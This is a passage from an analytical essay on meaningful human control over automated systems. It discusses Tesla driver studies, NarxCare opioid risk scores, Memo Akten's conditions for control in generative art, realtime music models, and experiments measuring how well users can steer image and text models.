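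For tracking, they asked whether the feature had behaved as Tesla's website describes and whether the driver expressed a sense of safety and trust in it. Lane keeping and blind-spot monitoring met both standards in more than 80 per cent of mentions. Emergency braking and collision warnings had a mixed record. One driver was grateful for an emergency stop that prevented a crash, while others complained of "phantom braking" for obstacles that did not exist. Some features worked as described but still disappointed the driver. One car braked hard for a vehicle turning some 200 metres ahead, and another stayed in its lane but passed too close to parked cars. No driver felt safe with a feature that had failed to work as described.

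*User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024) applied a different standard to the same interviews and got a different result. The test was whether the car had done what the driver wanted when it accelerated, braked, changed lanes or kept its lane. Added together, the paper's counts show that the car had failed this test in all 37 mentions of feeling unsafe and in 13 of the 54 mentions of feeling safe. One driver felt very safe because he or she almost always kept a foot on the accelerator, ready to override sudden braking. Feeling unsafe was therefore a much more reliable sign that tracking had failed than feeling safe was that it had succeeded.

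For tracing, Suryana and colleagues chose the driver as the accountable person, since Tesla assigns that role to drivers. They took their criteria from Tesla's instructions: staying alert with both hands on the wheel, being ready to correct the car, and accepting responsibility for it. Drivers' compliance varied with their confidence and with which of the two systems they were using. The criteria are convenient, but they partly measure obedience rather than understanding. One owner had found that bright sunlight can blind a side camera, but a driver can keep both hands on the wheel without knowing this.

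The interviews also suggest that the two conditions can conflict. One owner trusted the car to keep its lane and so paid less attention to the lane. The researchers counted this remark as a success for tracking, although it describes the inattention that tracing is supposed to exclude. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, concludes that drivers will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. A participant in the simulator likewise felt more responsible because the system was new and seemed untrustworthy. If Suryana is right, improving tracking makes it harder to keep drivers in the state of mind that tracing requires.

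### Designers, regulators and firefighters

In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) proposes mapping everyone who controls a car, not only the driver, by how close they are to it. The user and perhaps a remote supervisor are closest. The designers, the manufacturer and those who train users are further away, followed by the government, regulators and society at large. For each of them, an analyst asks how they can influence the system and whether they have the knowledge and ability to do so. Drivers can improve their control through experience, while people further away do so deliberately, for instance through a software update or a training course. Calvert also describes an earlier "cascade model", in which he and his colleagues scored how much meaningful control each person involved in automated driving could exert and combined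 the results into a score for the system.

Such a map is mainly useful for tracing. Calvert concedes that tracking is harder to include, because somebody must first define the relevant reasons for each system and check them. The map also shows only who could exercise control, which is weaker evidence than a record of somebody exercising it. For example, a regulator may have the power to withdraw a car from the road but never have examined it.

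Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, looked for measures that could apply during a mission. In their approach, called variable autonomy, how much a robot decides for itself can change during the work. They held a focus group with five experts to explore how to quantify meaningful human control while people and robots pass tasks between them. George and colleagues describe the resulting method as concentrating on tracing and using a computer firefighting game. It combines what people report with objective measurements, since people's impressions cannot establish that they have control. One relevant measure is situation awareness, or how well a person knows what is going on, which George and colleagues left out to spare their drivers a longer questionnaire. The experts' opinions can suggest what to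 measure, but they do not show whether the measures work.

### When a doctor has the last word

Researchers in medicine have argued about meaningful human control more than they have measured it. Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023) systematically reviewed the literature in *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* and found no robust concept of meaningful human control for health. They proposed studying how people enable, exercise and evaluate control. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026) adopts this three-part division and contrasts it with the European Union's AI Act, which focuses on whether a system is safe to operate and leaves that assessment mainly to the companies and institutions that supply and use it. Calvert thinks healthcare has no framework of its own yet because a human controller is always clearly in charge of the decision-support software.

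The American program NarxCare casts doubt on that explanation. It scores a patient's risk of misusing opioids, and doctors and pharmacists see the score when they decide about pain medication. The doctor can override the score, much as a driver can turn the wheel. But according to *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, 2026), a doctor who prescribes opioids despite a high score risks legal liability and even losing the right to practise. Liability usually encourages professionals to take responsibility for their judgment, but here it makes following the program the safe choice for the doctor.

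The score can also be wrong in ways that only the patient could explain. Its makers have not fully disclosed how it works, but the factors reportedly include a criminal record, past sexual assault and long journeys to a doctor or pharmacy, which people in the countryside make for ordinary reasons. In one study, 20 per cent of the patients whom the system flagged as possibly "shopping" for doctors and pharmacies had cancer. A hospital discharged a woman with endometriosis because of a high score, without letting her explain herself. Her record turned out to include her pet's medication.

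Pozzi and Santoni de Sio connect such cases to tracking by arguing that a system can respond only to reasons that reach it. If nobody believes patients, their reasons never enter the decision, and neither they nor their doctors have meaningful control over it. They call this epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging people in their capacity as knowers, and see three ways in which it keeps patients' reasons out. Clinicians may treat patients as a source of data and never ask what they know. Patients who are repeatedly disbelieved may lose the ability to explain themselves with confidence. Others may keep quiet because they expect the doctor to dismiss what they say. The evidence is strongest for the clinicians' part. In one study, clinicians reported declining to prescribe to new patients with a worrying profile, except for acute conditions that they could verify.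 The claim that patients fall silent because of the score is plausible but still a conjecture.

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio think that inviting patients to take part would not by itself solve the problem, because designers may translate patients' views into their own description of the problem and lose what the patients meant. More accurate data would not be enough either, since some relevant facts about pain and daily life can come only from the patient.

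In *Privilege Under Review* (*Philosophy of Medicine*, 2026), Hummel objects that such charges need more evidence. On Fricker's account, disbelief is unjust only if it comes from prejudice. A doctor who defers to a computer out of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on machines, may make a serious mistake without being prejudiced against anyone. It might even be right to give less weight to patients' and doctors' predictions of addiction if a program had a proven record of predicting it better. Hummel adds that other values, such as the patient's welfare, may sometimes outweigh epistemic justice, so he considers its connection with meaningful human control contingent.

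He accepts the charge against NarxCare because doctors are under pressure to give the program authority that is not justified. In one validation study, patients whom a component of the score flagged too readily were more likely to report disability, poor health and severe pain.

Hummel is right to ask for evidence of prejudice before anyone alleges an injustice, but the argument about tracking does not depend on that allegation. If a doctor ignores the fact that a patient has cancer, the decision fails to respond to a relevant reason, whether the cause is prejudice, fear of prosecution or too much trust in a computer. Even the accurate program Hummel imagines would not remove the need to listen to the patient. It might predict her risk of addiction better than she can, but she would still have to say how much risk she would accept for relief from pain.

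Scientists face the problem of the wolves and huskies too, such as when a neural network sorts medical images into cancer and non-cancer by some non-medical mark in the files. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) adapts the two conditions to such cases. A method or instrument meets the tracking condition if it responds to the standards of its discipline, and the tracing condition if at least one scientist can explain by those standards how it reached its result. The more fully the method meets the conditions, the more control scientists have. When psychiatrists choose which features of a brain scan a program will use, such as the thickness of the cortex, they can explain the choice to colleagues. If the program constructs its own features, explaining them is much harder. The philosopher Paul Humphreys fears that machine learning is pushing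 humans out of the centre of science for this reason. Ratti replies that scientists still control other parts of the work. He adds that a method can be easy to follow and still be bad, but control at least makes the fault easier to find.

### The same questions about a picture

The illustrator making a fox for the children's hospital could fill in a version of the drivers' questionnaire after each session with her image model.

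| What the drivers rated | Version for an image model | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| I had sufficient control | I had sufficient control over the picture | Yes, but only as a report of a feeling |
| The car understood my intentions | The model understood what I wanted | Yes, for what she wanted beforehand |
| I understood the car's behaviour | I understood how the model responds to me | Yes |
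| We worked towards the same goal | The model and I worked towards the same goal | Not if she found the goal in the picture |
| I felt responsible for the driving | I felt responsible for the picture | Only as two separate questions |
| I felt safe | I was confident that the picture would harm nobody | Only where some outcomes are clearly wrong |
| I trusted the car | I trusted the model | Only for a definite task |

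The statement about understanding the system's behaviour carries over best, because somebody can check the answer. The illustrator can predict what will happen if she changes "morning" to "evening", and then try it. The statement about responsibility has to be split into one about answering for the picture and one about whether it is her own work. The hospital could also cover the property that the simulator study left out by adding a statement about whether she knew which jobs the model was meant for. That would matter for the inhaler leaflet.

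The statements about trust and a shared goal depend on there being a right outcome. Every automated run in the simulator contained a dangerous failure, so a driver who gave the car a 10 for trust had trusted it too much. If the illustrator trusts her model to produce a pleasant fox, nothing comparable can show that she was mistaken, because no fact settles whether the fox is pleasant. Drivers want to avoid hitting the motorcyclist even before they see him. The illustrator, however, may have had no view about the blanket until the model made it striped. If she then likes the stripes, she can sincerely say that she and the model had the same goal. She would give that statement a high rating even if she had simply accepted whatever the model produced.

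Her behaviour also cannot confirm her ratings of control and of being understood. Torque conflict works as a measurement in driving because the driver and the automation are pushing the wheel in opposite directions. The closest equivalent for a picture might be the number of versions she rejects. But if she rejects forty pictures of a fox, the model may have kept failing to follow her instructions, or she may have enjoyed looking and changed her mind as she went. If she accepts the third, she may have excellent control, or she may just have low standards for the picture.

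George and colleagues recommend that such experiments begin with a situation in which the person's reasons and the system's behaviour may conflict. For the illustrator, researchers could have the software secretly drop "morning" from her prompt, so that the fox sits in evening light. Something has gone wrong if a driver lets the car hit the motorcyclist, but if the illustrator sends the evening picture to the hospital, she may have missed the change or seen it and liked it better.

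## Intent, predictability and accountability, the conditions proposed for creative work

Memo Akten, an artist who had built interactive software for almost two decades, looked for a standard of control that would suit people who discover what they want while they work. The phrase "meaningful human control" in his doctoral thesis at Goldsmiths, University of London, *Deep Visual Instruments* (Akten, 2021), comes from Horowitz and Scharre's primer on weapons. Akten agreed with Roff and Moyes that a person who presses a button when a computer prompts them to does not have meaningful control.

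Governments need a line between enough control and too little because they have to decide whether a weapon is acceptable, but Akten sees no need for such a line in art. He treats meaningful human control as a continuum and compares it with creativity, which also comes in degrees, so a system can allow more of it, less of it or none. He also puts expression alongside accountability, so the work should show who made it and someone should answer for it.

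### The three conditions

Akten's conditions are intent, predictability, and accountability together with expression. Intent requires that the system and a person's interaction with it can incorporate the person's intent and translate it into the output. The person can start without a goal, but if one forms as they explore, the interaction should "both deliver, and guide that intent".

Predictability requires that a person can eventually understand the system well enough to predict the outcome of their actions and feel some control over it. They do not have to do this perfectly.

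Akten considers a person accountable for an outcome if the system is predictable enough and has turned their intent into that outcome, because their informed and conscious decisions led to it. He describes expression as the same condition seen from the person's side. The outcome represents what they sought to produce and "contains their personal, expressive signature".

Tracking and tracing do not specify whose reasons count or who has to understand the system. Akten holds that the person making the work must have both the intent and the understanding.

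He is less clear about where control begins. He calls his conditions "necessary and sufficient", which sounds like a threshold, and says that a system too unpredictable to learn allows no meaningful control. These claims are consistent with the continuum if the conditions mark its bottom and everything above that is a matter of degree, but someone still has to decide how much predictability is enough.

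The illustrator can also be accountable for something that doesn't express her, such as the random stripes on the fox's blanket. The reverse happens if she fine-tunes a model on her own drawings and it generates a thousand pictures in her recognizable style. She has never looked at these pictures and made no decision about any one of them.

### A button and a row of faders

Akten tests his idea on a system that makes beautiful pictures and has a single control, a button labelled "generate". He thought this accurately described common practice at the time. People trained a model on a collection of images, took random samples from it, and controlled the pictures only by choosing among them.

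He then replaces the button with a row of sliding faders. The faders might do nothing, only change the seed of a random number generator, or have a real effect that the person cannot work out. Akten regards all three versions as equivalent, and none gives the person meaningful control. The last version is common, because the numbers in a latent vector usually do not correspond to anything a person could name. One fader might make the heron larger, darken the sky and change the roofs all at once.

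The equivalence holds only if the effect is impossible to learn. A beginner on the violin cannot predict what the bow will do either, but can learn to with practice, and Akten's definition allows for this with the word "eventually". Researchers can also make a latent vector easier to learn by finding directions in it that each change one recognisable property. The fader test therefore applies to a person and an interface together, after the person has had a fair amount of practice.

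### Whether choosing is a way of making

Akten sets curation aside because he wants to enhance the act of creation, not the selection of outputs, which he calls an act of discrimination. Selecting training data affects every possible output rather than an individual picture, and training can take weeks or months. Yet he praises Helena Sarin, Sofia Crespo and Anna Ridler, who painstakingly select or create their own training data. He says anyone can recognise their pictures immediately, and he grants that they exercise very high levels of meaningful human control.

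Akten presents the exclusion of curation as a limit on his research, which looks for additional control "at the algorithmic level". That is reasonable, because training data and faders control different things. The bookseller can use her twenty ink drawings to give every heron her line, but not to make one particular heron turn its head. If Akten meant that curation is not control, this concession would refute him, because these artists achieve the personal signature that his definition requires.

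The case for selecting outputs is weaker because the pictures already exist, but it becomes stronger when the choice informs the next attempt. In *On Vector Agency*, Arielli places this kind of repeated selection in the middle of a five-level spectrum. At the lowest level, the user types a minimal prompt such as "sunset" and leaves nearly everything to the system. At the second, the user writes a detailed prompt that specifies subject and style. The third is curation, in which the user generates many candidates and selects among them. At the fourth, the user edits the result, for instance by masking a distorted hand and regenerating that area. The highest level is technical control, which ranges from setting seeds and supplying sketches to retraining the model on new data.

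Arielli ranks these practices by how much the user intervenes, and Akten's conditions would sometimes give a different order. Setting a seed is at Arielli's highest level, but Akten uses it as an example of a useless fader. Retraining the model is also at that level, although its effect on any single picture is hard to predict. Someone who masks and regenerates a hand in a picture intervenes less but may be much better able to predict what will change.

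They also differ over surprise. Arielli thinks total control would defeat the purpose of a generative system, and compares it to a kaleidoscope, in which chance produces the patterns but geometry keeps them coherent. Akten can accept this because he never asks for perfect prediction, and a person can know what kind of pattern the next turn will bring without knowing the exact pattern.

### Playing the system like an instrument

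Akten combines meaningful control with a second idea, realtime continuous control, which he takes from cybernetics and control theory. The person and the system form a closed loop in which the person constantly watches the output and adjusts it, as a pianist listens while playing. One of his models for this kind of control is the eighteenth-century ocular harpsichord, which projected coloured light with every key press.

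He reports that his realtime systems ran at no fewer than 15 frames a second and usually showed the effect of an action within one or two frames, so the delay was between 16 and 130 milliseconds. At 15 frames a second, two frames last about 133 milliseconds, and at 60 a single frame lasts about 17. (He also writes that one of the systems ran at 10 to 20 frames a second on a laptop, so the minimum was not strict.)

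Akten keeps the two kinds of control separate because a person can have either without the other. The video editor Adobe Premiere gives its users meaningful control, but they do not perform with it live. A fader may respond within 16 milliseconds and still give no meaningful control if its effect is incomprehensible. Speed matters because it helps people learn. Someone who immediately sees the result of every small movement can try things without a goal, notice what the system does and begin to aim for particular results. Akten also hoped his systems would produce some of the absorption, or flow, that musicians feel when they play, but he did not test this.

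### Three early experiments

The first of the five systems Akten built was a program that drew lines on a canvas and used an image classifier to assess which strokes brought the drawing closer to a chosen subject. It drew a recognisable 3 with a simple classifier for handwritten digits, but with a far more accurate classifier for photographs it drew what looked like random noise, which the classifier labelled a meerkat with 100 per cent confidence. Akten gave up on the system before designing any controls for a person.

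For the second, Akten trained separate language models on about two dozen kinds of text, including Shakespeare, the King James Bible, love songs and the Linux source code. Each model computed probabilities for the next character, and the software mixed them in proportions that the user could change with faders, even in the middle of a word. An equal mixture of love songs and source code produced the phrase "static unsigned love". The faders allowed exact percentages, but Akten noticed a difference only when he moved one by about 25 points. He therefore added a sensor that let a performer mix the styles less precisely by moving a hand through the air.

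The third system, *Hello World*, trained a network on a live camera image while the user adjusted the training process with faders. Akten held up a red phone for a few seconds, put it down and raised his empty hand. The phone remained in the generated picture and faded only as training continued. The simplest training method was the least stable but the easiest to play. Adam, a more advanced method, adjusts its own step sizes, which counteracts sudden changes. Akten never gained as much control over its special settings.

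### *Learning to See*

*Learning to See* turns a live camera image into waves, fire, clouds, flowers or deep space. It uses pix2pix, a network that learns to convert one kind of image into another. Developers normally train it on matching pairs, such as the outline of a handbag and a photograph of the same handbag. Akten, Fiebrink and Grierson (2020) supplied only the photographs, 5,000 to 10,000 for each model they illustrate, and had the program compute the other half of each pair.

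Each time the program used a photograph, it enlarged it by a random amount of up to 30 per cent, cropped it and sometimes flipped it. It then made a grey copy, shrank the copy to a twenty-fourth of its width and height, and enlarged it again. An image 512 pixels wide is reduced in this way to about 21 blurred patches across. Finally the program varied the copy's brightness by up to 20 per cent and its contrast by up to 15 per cent. Over 500,000 training steps, with four images in each, the network learned to restore the original from the grey blur:

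G(f(y)) ≈ y

Here y is the photograph, f is the set of filters that blur it, and G is the network. During a performance, the program applies similar filters to the camera image:

picture = G(fₚ(camera image))

The letter p stands for the settings the user can change. A crumpled cloth on a table becomes a grey blur, and a network trained on flowers fills the blur with petals.

This design makes the faders understandable by connecting them to f instead of to the latent vector. The filters do simple things, such as darkening an image, smoothing outlines or swapping light and dark, and the user sees the result at once. They can also change what the image depicts. With the deep-space model, a dark setting produces distant galaxies, and a brighter one gradually brings in glowing clouds of gas.

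Akten could not tell the system to treat a particular object as a particular part of the picture. While playing with it, he found that a headphone earpiece placed on a cloth became the centre of a flower, and from then on he used earpieces that way. His conditions describe this sequence, in which the user moves from aimless play to predicting the result and then to choosing it deliberately. Speed made this possible, so he kept his own, older version of pix2pix when a newer one offered higher resolution. On his hardware, at the size he was using, the newer version ran at only 5 frames a second, while his ran at 15.

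### *Deep Meditations*

The fifth system makes long films and deliberately omits realtime control. Its network takes only a latent vector as input, with no prompt, sketch or camera image. A film is therefore a path through the space of possible vectors, with one vector for each frame. Giving that path a story is difficult because the person choosing the numbers can't interpret them.

Akten's solution lets people edit footage instead of numbers. The software generates short random journeys through the latent space and saves each one both as a video and as the sequence of vectors that produced it. The artist cuts and arranges the videos in an ordinary video editor, Kdenlive. A script then reads the editing project and makes the same cuts in the vector sequences. Each preview frame can show 28 small pictures, made by decoding the same vector with 28 versions of the network saved 100 training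 steps apart.

The edited vectors serve as keyframes, and the software computes the path between them. One method is spherical interpolation, which moves from vector a to vector b along an arc:

z(t) = [sin((1 − t)ω) / sin ω]·a + [sin(tω) / sin ω]·b

The angle between the two vectors is ω, and t rises from 0 to 1. This method left discontinuities at the keyframes. Akten removed them with another method, which he calls physical interpolation.

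*Deep Meditations* weakens his case against curation. The journeys are random, and the artist gives the film its story by selecting and ordering them, much as a documentary editor does with footage that others shot. Few people would say such an editor merely discriminates and does not create.

### What one artist can establish

Akten asked whether each system introduced any control where there had been none, whether that control worked in real time, and whether he could use it to make works that carried his own intent and signature. He also considered how the public and other practitioners responded, but ran no user studies.

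His experience shows that at least one person can learn to play these systems, which refutes the idea that neural networks leave an artist only a button to press. It gives little indication of how long another person would need to learn, since he had designed the software himself. He also judged for himself whether the work bore his signature. Such judgments may be unreliable, because drivers in the Delft simulator gave varying ratings of how well the car understood them, although it never adapted to them. The popularity of his videos is even weaker evidence of control, since viewers can enjoy a wave made from a cloth without knowing how much of it he foresaw.

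Other artists provide some independent support. Patrick Tresset built a similar system and covered parts of his drawing with a hand to see how they affected the output. Scott Eaton drew creases and overhangs to see how his model would shade them, then crumpled the paper. Both were learning to predict their systems. But Tresset had trained his models on thousands of drawings by robots he had built, and Eaton had used thousands of his own photographs of the human body, so much of what makes their results distinctive probably comes from the data.

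When Akten exhibited *Learning to See*, some visitors smiled and left after a few seconds, while others spent many minutes arranging a bouquet. The longer visits suggest that those visitors felt they were making progress. Akten could have tested predictability more directly by asking visitors what would happen if they moved the cloth.

### A research question for generative AI

Epstein, Hertzmann and colleagues (2023) brought the conditions to a wider audience in *Art and the science of generative AI*, a white paper that expands an article in *Science*. Akten was one of its 14 authors. They use meaningful human control to support their view that generative AI is a tool for human creators and not an artist in its own right. They repeat Akten's conditions and ask how control relates to each, which existing ways of using generative AI already allow it, and how developers could add more. They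 suggest looking at both the interface and controls inside the model, and want inputs that let users change the output in fine detail.

Epstein and colleagues also say that artists can exert their intention by selecting training data, writing prompts and choosing how to use the generated material later, all of which the thesis had set aside. They think this has become necessary because popular tools have a strong style of their own, which makes it hard for a casual viewer to recognise an individual artist. Earlier computer artists usually wrote their own software, so the style it produced was their own.

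Their treatment of accountability fits less well with the thesis. They repeat Akten's argument that people are accountable for a result because they could predict it and intended it. But they also point to a long tradition of art systems designed to produce unexpected outputs, and insist that the people who make such systems are responsible for what comes out. That seems right, and it means that accountability does not require predictability. Predictability matters more for expression, because a person cannot use a system to say something in particular without some idea of what it will produce.

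### Realtime music models

Several music models from 2025 and 2026 come close to the instruments that Akten had in mind. Fast generation alone does not make a model an instrument, because a program can produce a three-minute song in ten seconds without letting anyone steer the song while it plays. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) distinguishes fast generation from streaming and from taking part in a live performance. In *Live Music Models*, Google DeepMind's Lyria Team (2025) requires a live model to generate audio at least as fast as the audio plays, continue from both the user's controls and its own past output, and respond to the controls with little delay.

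The team released two such models, Magenta RealTime, which anyone can download, and the more powerful Lyria RealTime, which runs on Google's servers. Both generate music in chunks of two seconds, based on the previous ten. Users type prompts such as "techno" and "flute" and set a weight for each. The model works from the weighted average,

c = ΣwᵢM(cᵢ) / Σwᵢ

where M turns each prompt cᵢ into a list of numbers and wᵢ is its weight. As *DEMON* (2026), a paper on a competing music engine, points out, a change to the controls of Lyria RealTime takes effect only when the next chunk begins. The delay is thus at least two seconds, about fifteen times Akten's upper limit.

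Unlike Akten, the Lyria Team asked other people about control. Five music enthusiasts each explored Lyria RealTime for about 20 minutes and then described how much control they felt they had. One called it "extremely accurate" with one or two prompts but found it less predictable as he added more. Another had good control over the initial sound but "a lot less control" over fine adjustments, because a new prompt could suddenly take over the music. Sometimes a melody he liked disappeared, and he could not get it back. Participants still enjoyed the small variations they had not asked for, and one compared the experience to playing with other musicians.

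These users only partly met Akten's conditions. They could express a broad intent but not a precise one, and the model became harder to predict as they asked more of it. The evidence is weak because it comes from five people in a developer's own study, and 20 minutes is too short to show what they would eventually have learned. The interface also included a "chaos" control for how unpredictable the music should be, which is compatible with Akten's view as long as the user can learn what more chaos sounds like.

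In June 2026 Magenta, Google's music research group, released a successor, Magenta RealTime 2, which runs on a laptop. It generates 40-millisecond frames instead of two-second chunks, and the total delay has fallen from about three seconds to about 200 milliseconds. Musicians can now play it from a keyboard. When they hold down a chord, according to Magenta, the model generates a whole ensemble that follows the harmony. They can also set whether the model may add notes and whether it controls the timing of each note's start.

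The keyboard makes the system much more predictable, because pianists already know which key gives which pitch. They control the harmony closely and leave much of the rest to the model. But 200 milliseconds is still longer than any delay Akten reported. At 120 beats per minute, a sixteenth note lasts 125 milliseconds, so a drum stroke would arrive more than a sixteenth note late. For this reason, Magenta found it infeasible to let players control individual drum hits directly, and only lets them switch the drums off.

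It is less clear whether musicians can give the results a personal signature. Everyone who downloads the model starts from the same training material, about 71,000 hours of mostly instrumental stock music. Magenta plans to let musicians train it further on their own recordings, which is the kind of control that Akten had set aside.

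## Whether people can get a model to produce what they want

The five music enthusiasts who tried Lyria RealTime could report only how much control they felt they had. A more direct test of control gives people a target and checks how close they get. If they miss, the model may be unable to produce the target, or it may be able to but they cannot get it to do so. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to distinguish these two causes.

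### Two gaps

Vafa and colleagues describe a user's purpose as a reward function r, which gives every possible picture a score for how well it would serve that purpose. Let X be the set of all possible pictures and S the producible set, which contains only those the model can generate. Write r*(X) and r*(S) for the best scores in each set, and r(h) for the score of the picture that the person ends up with. The total shortfall is r*(X) − r(h). Subtracting r*(S) and adding it back splits the shortfall in two:

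r*(X) − r(h) = [r*(X) − r*(S)] + [r*(S) − r(h)]

The first bracket is the producibility gap and the second is the steerability gap. Neither can be negative, because S is part of X and the person's picture is in S.

Suppose the bookseller would give the best imaginable heron a 10 and the best heron her model can produce a 9. After an evening of prompting, she has one she would give a 5. The producibility gap is the 1 point between the best imaginable heron and the model's best, and the steerability gap is the 4 points between the model's best and hers. Even with a model that could draw the perfect heron, she might still end up with a 5. Vafa and colleagues point out that the usual measures of image quality reflect only the producibility gap. Developers can reduce that gap with more training data or a different architecture, but reducing the steerability gap may require a different interface.

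### Copying the model's own picture

The steerability gap is hard to measure directly. Nobody can read a user's reward function, and nobody can search everything a model might produce for the best match. Vafa and colleagues avoid both problems by generating a picture, showing it to someone and asking them to reproduce it with the same model. This gives the person a known goal g, and the score of any picture x is its distance from that goal with a minus sign:

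r(x) = −d(g, x)

The goal itself gets the best possible score, 0. Since the model has already produced the goal, r*(X) and r*(S) are both 0, so there is no producibility gap. Any remaining distance from the goal is the steerability gap.

The researchers tested ten image models from 2022 to 2024, including DALL-E 2 and 3 and several versions of Stable Diffusion. They made 554 goal images from randomly chosen captions. The 277 participants had five tries at each goal and saw the result of each prompt before writing the next. Other people judged the 2,770 pictures. They found 60 per cent unsatisfactory as substitutes for the goal, and would have been very satisfied with only 10 per cent. The fifth picture was closer to the goal than the first 62 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no progress. Across models, this figure ranged from 51 per cent for one version of Stable Diffusion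 3 to 74 per cent for Photon-flash.

Poor descriptions were only part of the problem. Judges also compared each prompt with the goal picture and the picture the model had made from that prompt. They thought the prompt described the goal picture better in 54 per cent of cases for first prompts and 62 per cent for fifth prompts. In those cases, the model had made a picture that fit the prompt less well than the goal picture did.

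Some of the measured gap also comes from random noise that no wording could remove. Participants did not know the seed behind the goal image, so even someone who guessed the original caption word for word would have got a different picture. Vafa and colleagues reply that people are in the same position in ordinary use. That is true, but the 60 per cent still reflects the noise as well as the prompting. When they let people choose seeds as well as prompts in a separate survey, average similarity to the goal hardly changed, at 0.674 instead of 0.672 on DreamSim, a program trained to judge similarity as people do. This supports Akten's view that a fader which only changes the seed gives nobody meaningful control.

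### How much of the progress was luck

On average, the best of each person's five pictures was 23 per cent more similar to the goal than their first. Some gain would occur even if people learned nothing, just as the best of five throws of a die averages about 5.4 while the first averages 3.5.

To estimate how much of the improvement was due to chance, Vafa and colleagues took 100 of the human attempts and gave GPT-4o, a language model, only the first prompt from each, without the goal or any of the pictures. They asked it for four variations with more detail, generated a picture from each, and kept the one closest to the goal. With as many rewrites as the people had made, this method achieved 52 per cent of the human improvement. With 20 rewrites, it achieved 87 per cent.

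The blind procedure started from a prompt that somebody had written while looking at the goal, so it kept most of what that person had managed to convey. The 52 per cent applies only to what came afterwards, so it does not mean that half of what people did was luck. Even the 52 per cent cannot be put down entirely to chance, because GPT-4o may have learned something about which prompts work well, although any detail it invented could match the goal only by accident.

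In terms of the tracking condition, the rewrites did not respond to the goal. GPT-4o would have written the same ones for any goal image that led to the same first prompt. Only the first prompt and the final selection depended on the goal. Selecting a picture has no effect on how it was made, as with the bookseller's choice among 64 herons, so a good final result is weak evidence of control unless we know how many other pictures the person rejected.

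Comparing the first and fifth pictures avoids this problem, because by chance alone the fifth would be no better on average than the first. The 62 per cent therefore indicates some real learning, though not much.

A larger experiment gives better evidence that people learn. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce an image in ten tries. They scored each prompt by the average similarity of ten generated images, to reduce the effect of chance. People using DALL-E 3 came closer to the target than people using DALL-E 2. When the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3, they obtained about half of this advantage. The other half came from how people wrote for DALL-E 3, with prompts that were 24 per cent longer. Those prompts brought no reliable benefit on DALL-E 2, so people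 had adapted to what DALL-E 3 could do. The total advantage was modest, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The targets were stock photographs and designs, not the models' own output, so the results mix the two gaps.

In a third group, GPT-4 rewrote each prompt before DALL-E 3 received it, as the product did by default. This erased 58 per cent of the newer model's advantage. Blind rewriting had succeeded in the first experiment, but the two experiments measured different things. A rewriter that does not know the goal adds variety, which helps if somebody keeps the best of several results, as in the first experiment, but can easily lower the average, which Jahani and colleagues measured. Their participants also did not know about the rewriting, so they were trying to learn from pictures made with words they had never written.

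### Rewriting a headline

Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller version of their test on five language models, with 62 people and 118 headlines. A model rewrote a news headline in a particular style, and participants then tried to get the same rewrite from the original headline. The researchers banned words that appeared in the rewrite but not in the original, so that participants couldn't dictate the answer.

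In one case, the target was to turn a headline about what James Gandolfini's son had learned into "Progeny of 'Sopranos' Icon: A Critical Analysis of Michael Gandolfini's Artistic Evolution". The participant asked for something like a sceptical scientific article, and the model's first attempt included the phrases "Artistic Evolution" and "A Critical Examination". After four more rounds of instructions, both phrases were gone. Overall, judges found the last headline closer to the target than the first only 47 per cent of the time, which is consistent with no progress at all, and they were very satisfied with fewer than one headline in five.

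The ban makes these results hard to apply to ordinary writing. People who know which words they want can type them, so they need a model mainly when they know the tone or effect they want but not the wording. Banning the words imitates that situation, but it also rules out hints they would naturally give, such as asking the model to mention *The Sopranos*.

### Choosing instead of rewriting

If people struggle to put a picture into words, they might do better by pointing at one. In a further test with 500 people, everyone began with a prompt. One group then rewrote it four times. The others saw two variations of their current picture in each of four rounds, and either moved to one of them or stayed where they were. The program made each variation by mixing fresh noise ε into the latent vector z:

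z′ = [(1 − s)z + sε] / √(s² + (1 − s)²)

When s is small, the new picture stays close to the old one, and when s is 1 it starts from entirely new noise. The square root keeps the mixture at its normal strength. For one version of the test, the researchers also trained the program to choose a useful s for each round, using 60,000 practice runs with a simulated user that always picked the picture closest to the goal.

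| Method | Everyday scenes: average gain in similarity | Everyday scenes: last picture closer than first | Patterned tiles: average gain in similarity | Patterned tiles: last picture closer than first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 | 55% | 0.029 | 56% |
| Choosing among variations | 0.040 | 62% | 0.053 | 67% |
| Choosing, with trained step sizes | 0.053 | 74% | 0.072 | 71% |

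With trained step sizes, people who chose between pictures improved more than twice as much as people who rewrote prompts. The comparison somewhat favours those who chose, because they saw two new pictures in each round instead of one and could keep a good picture when the new ones were worse. For those who rewrote, a bad fifth prompt counted against them even if they had done well on the third. The test used Stable Diffusion 1.4, a small model from 2022, because the researchers needed access to its latent vectors.

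Even so, the result does not fit well with Akten's account of control. People got closer to their goal without having to predict what the system would produce, because they only had to recognise the better picture when they saw it. A system can therefore become more steerable without becoming more predictable. That may be good enough for the bookseller, who just wants a heron for her window, but an artist who wants to learn the system as an instrument would gain much less.

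### What copying leaves out

Steerability gives people control only if the model can also produce a wide range of outputs. A model that can produce only one picture is perfectly steerable, because every user gets the best result it can produce. If that picture is a heron the bookseller would score at 4, her steerability gap is zero and her producibility gap is 6. She is worse off than with the first model, which got her to 5, and she has no influence over the picture. Vafa and colleagues restricted a version of Stable Diffusion to one, two or three seeds, and found that people could steer it more closely but that its output came less close to pictures made by other models.

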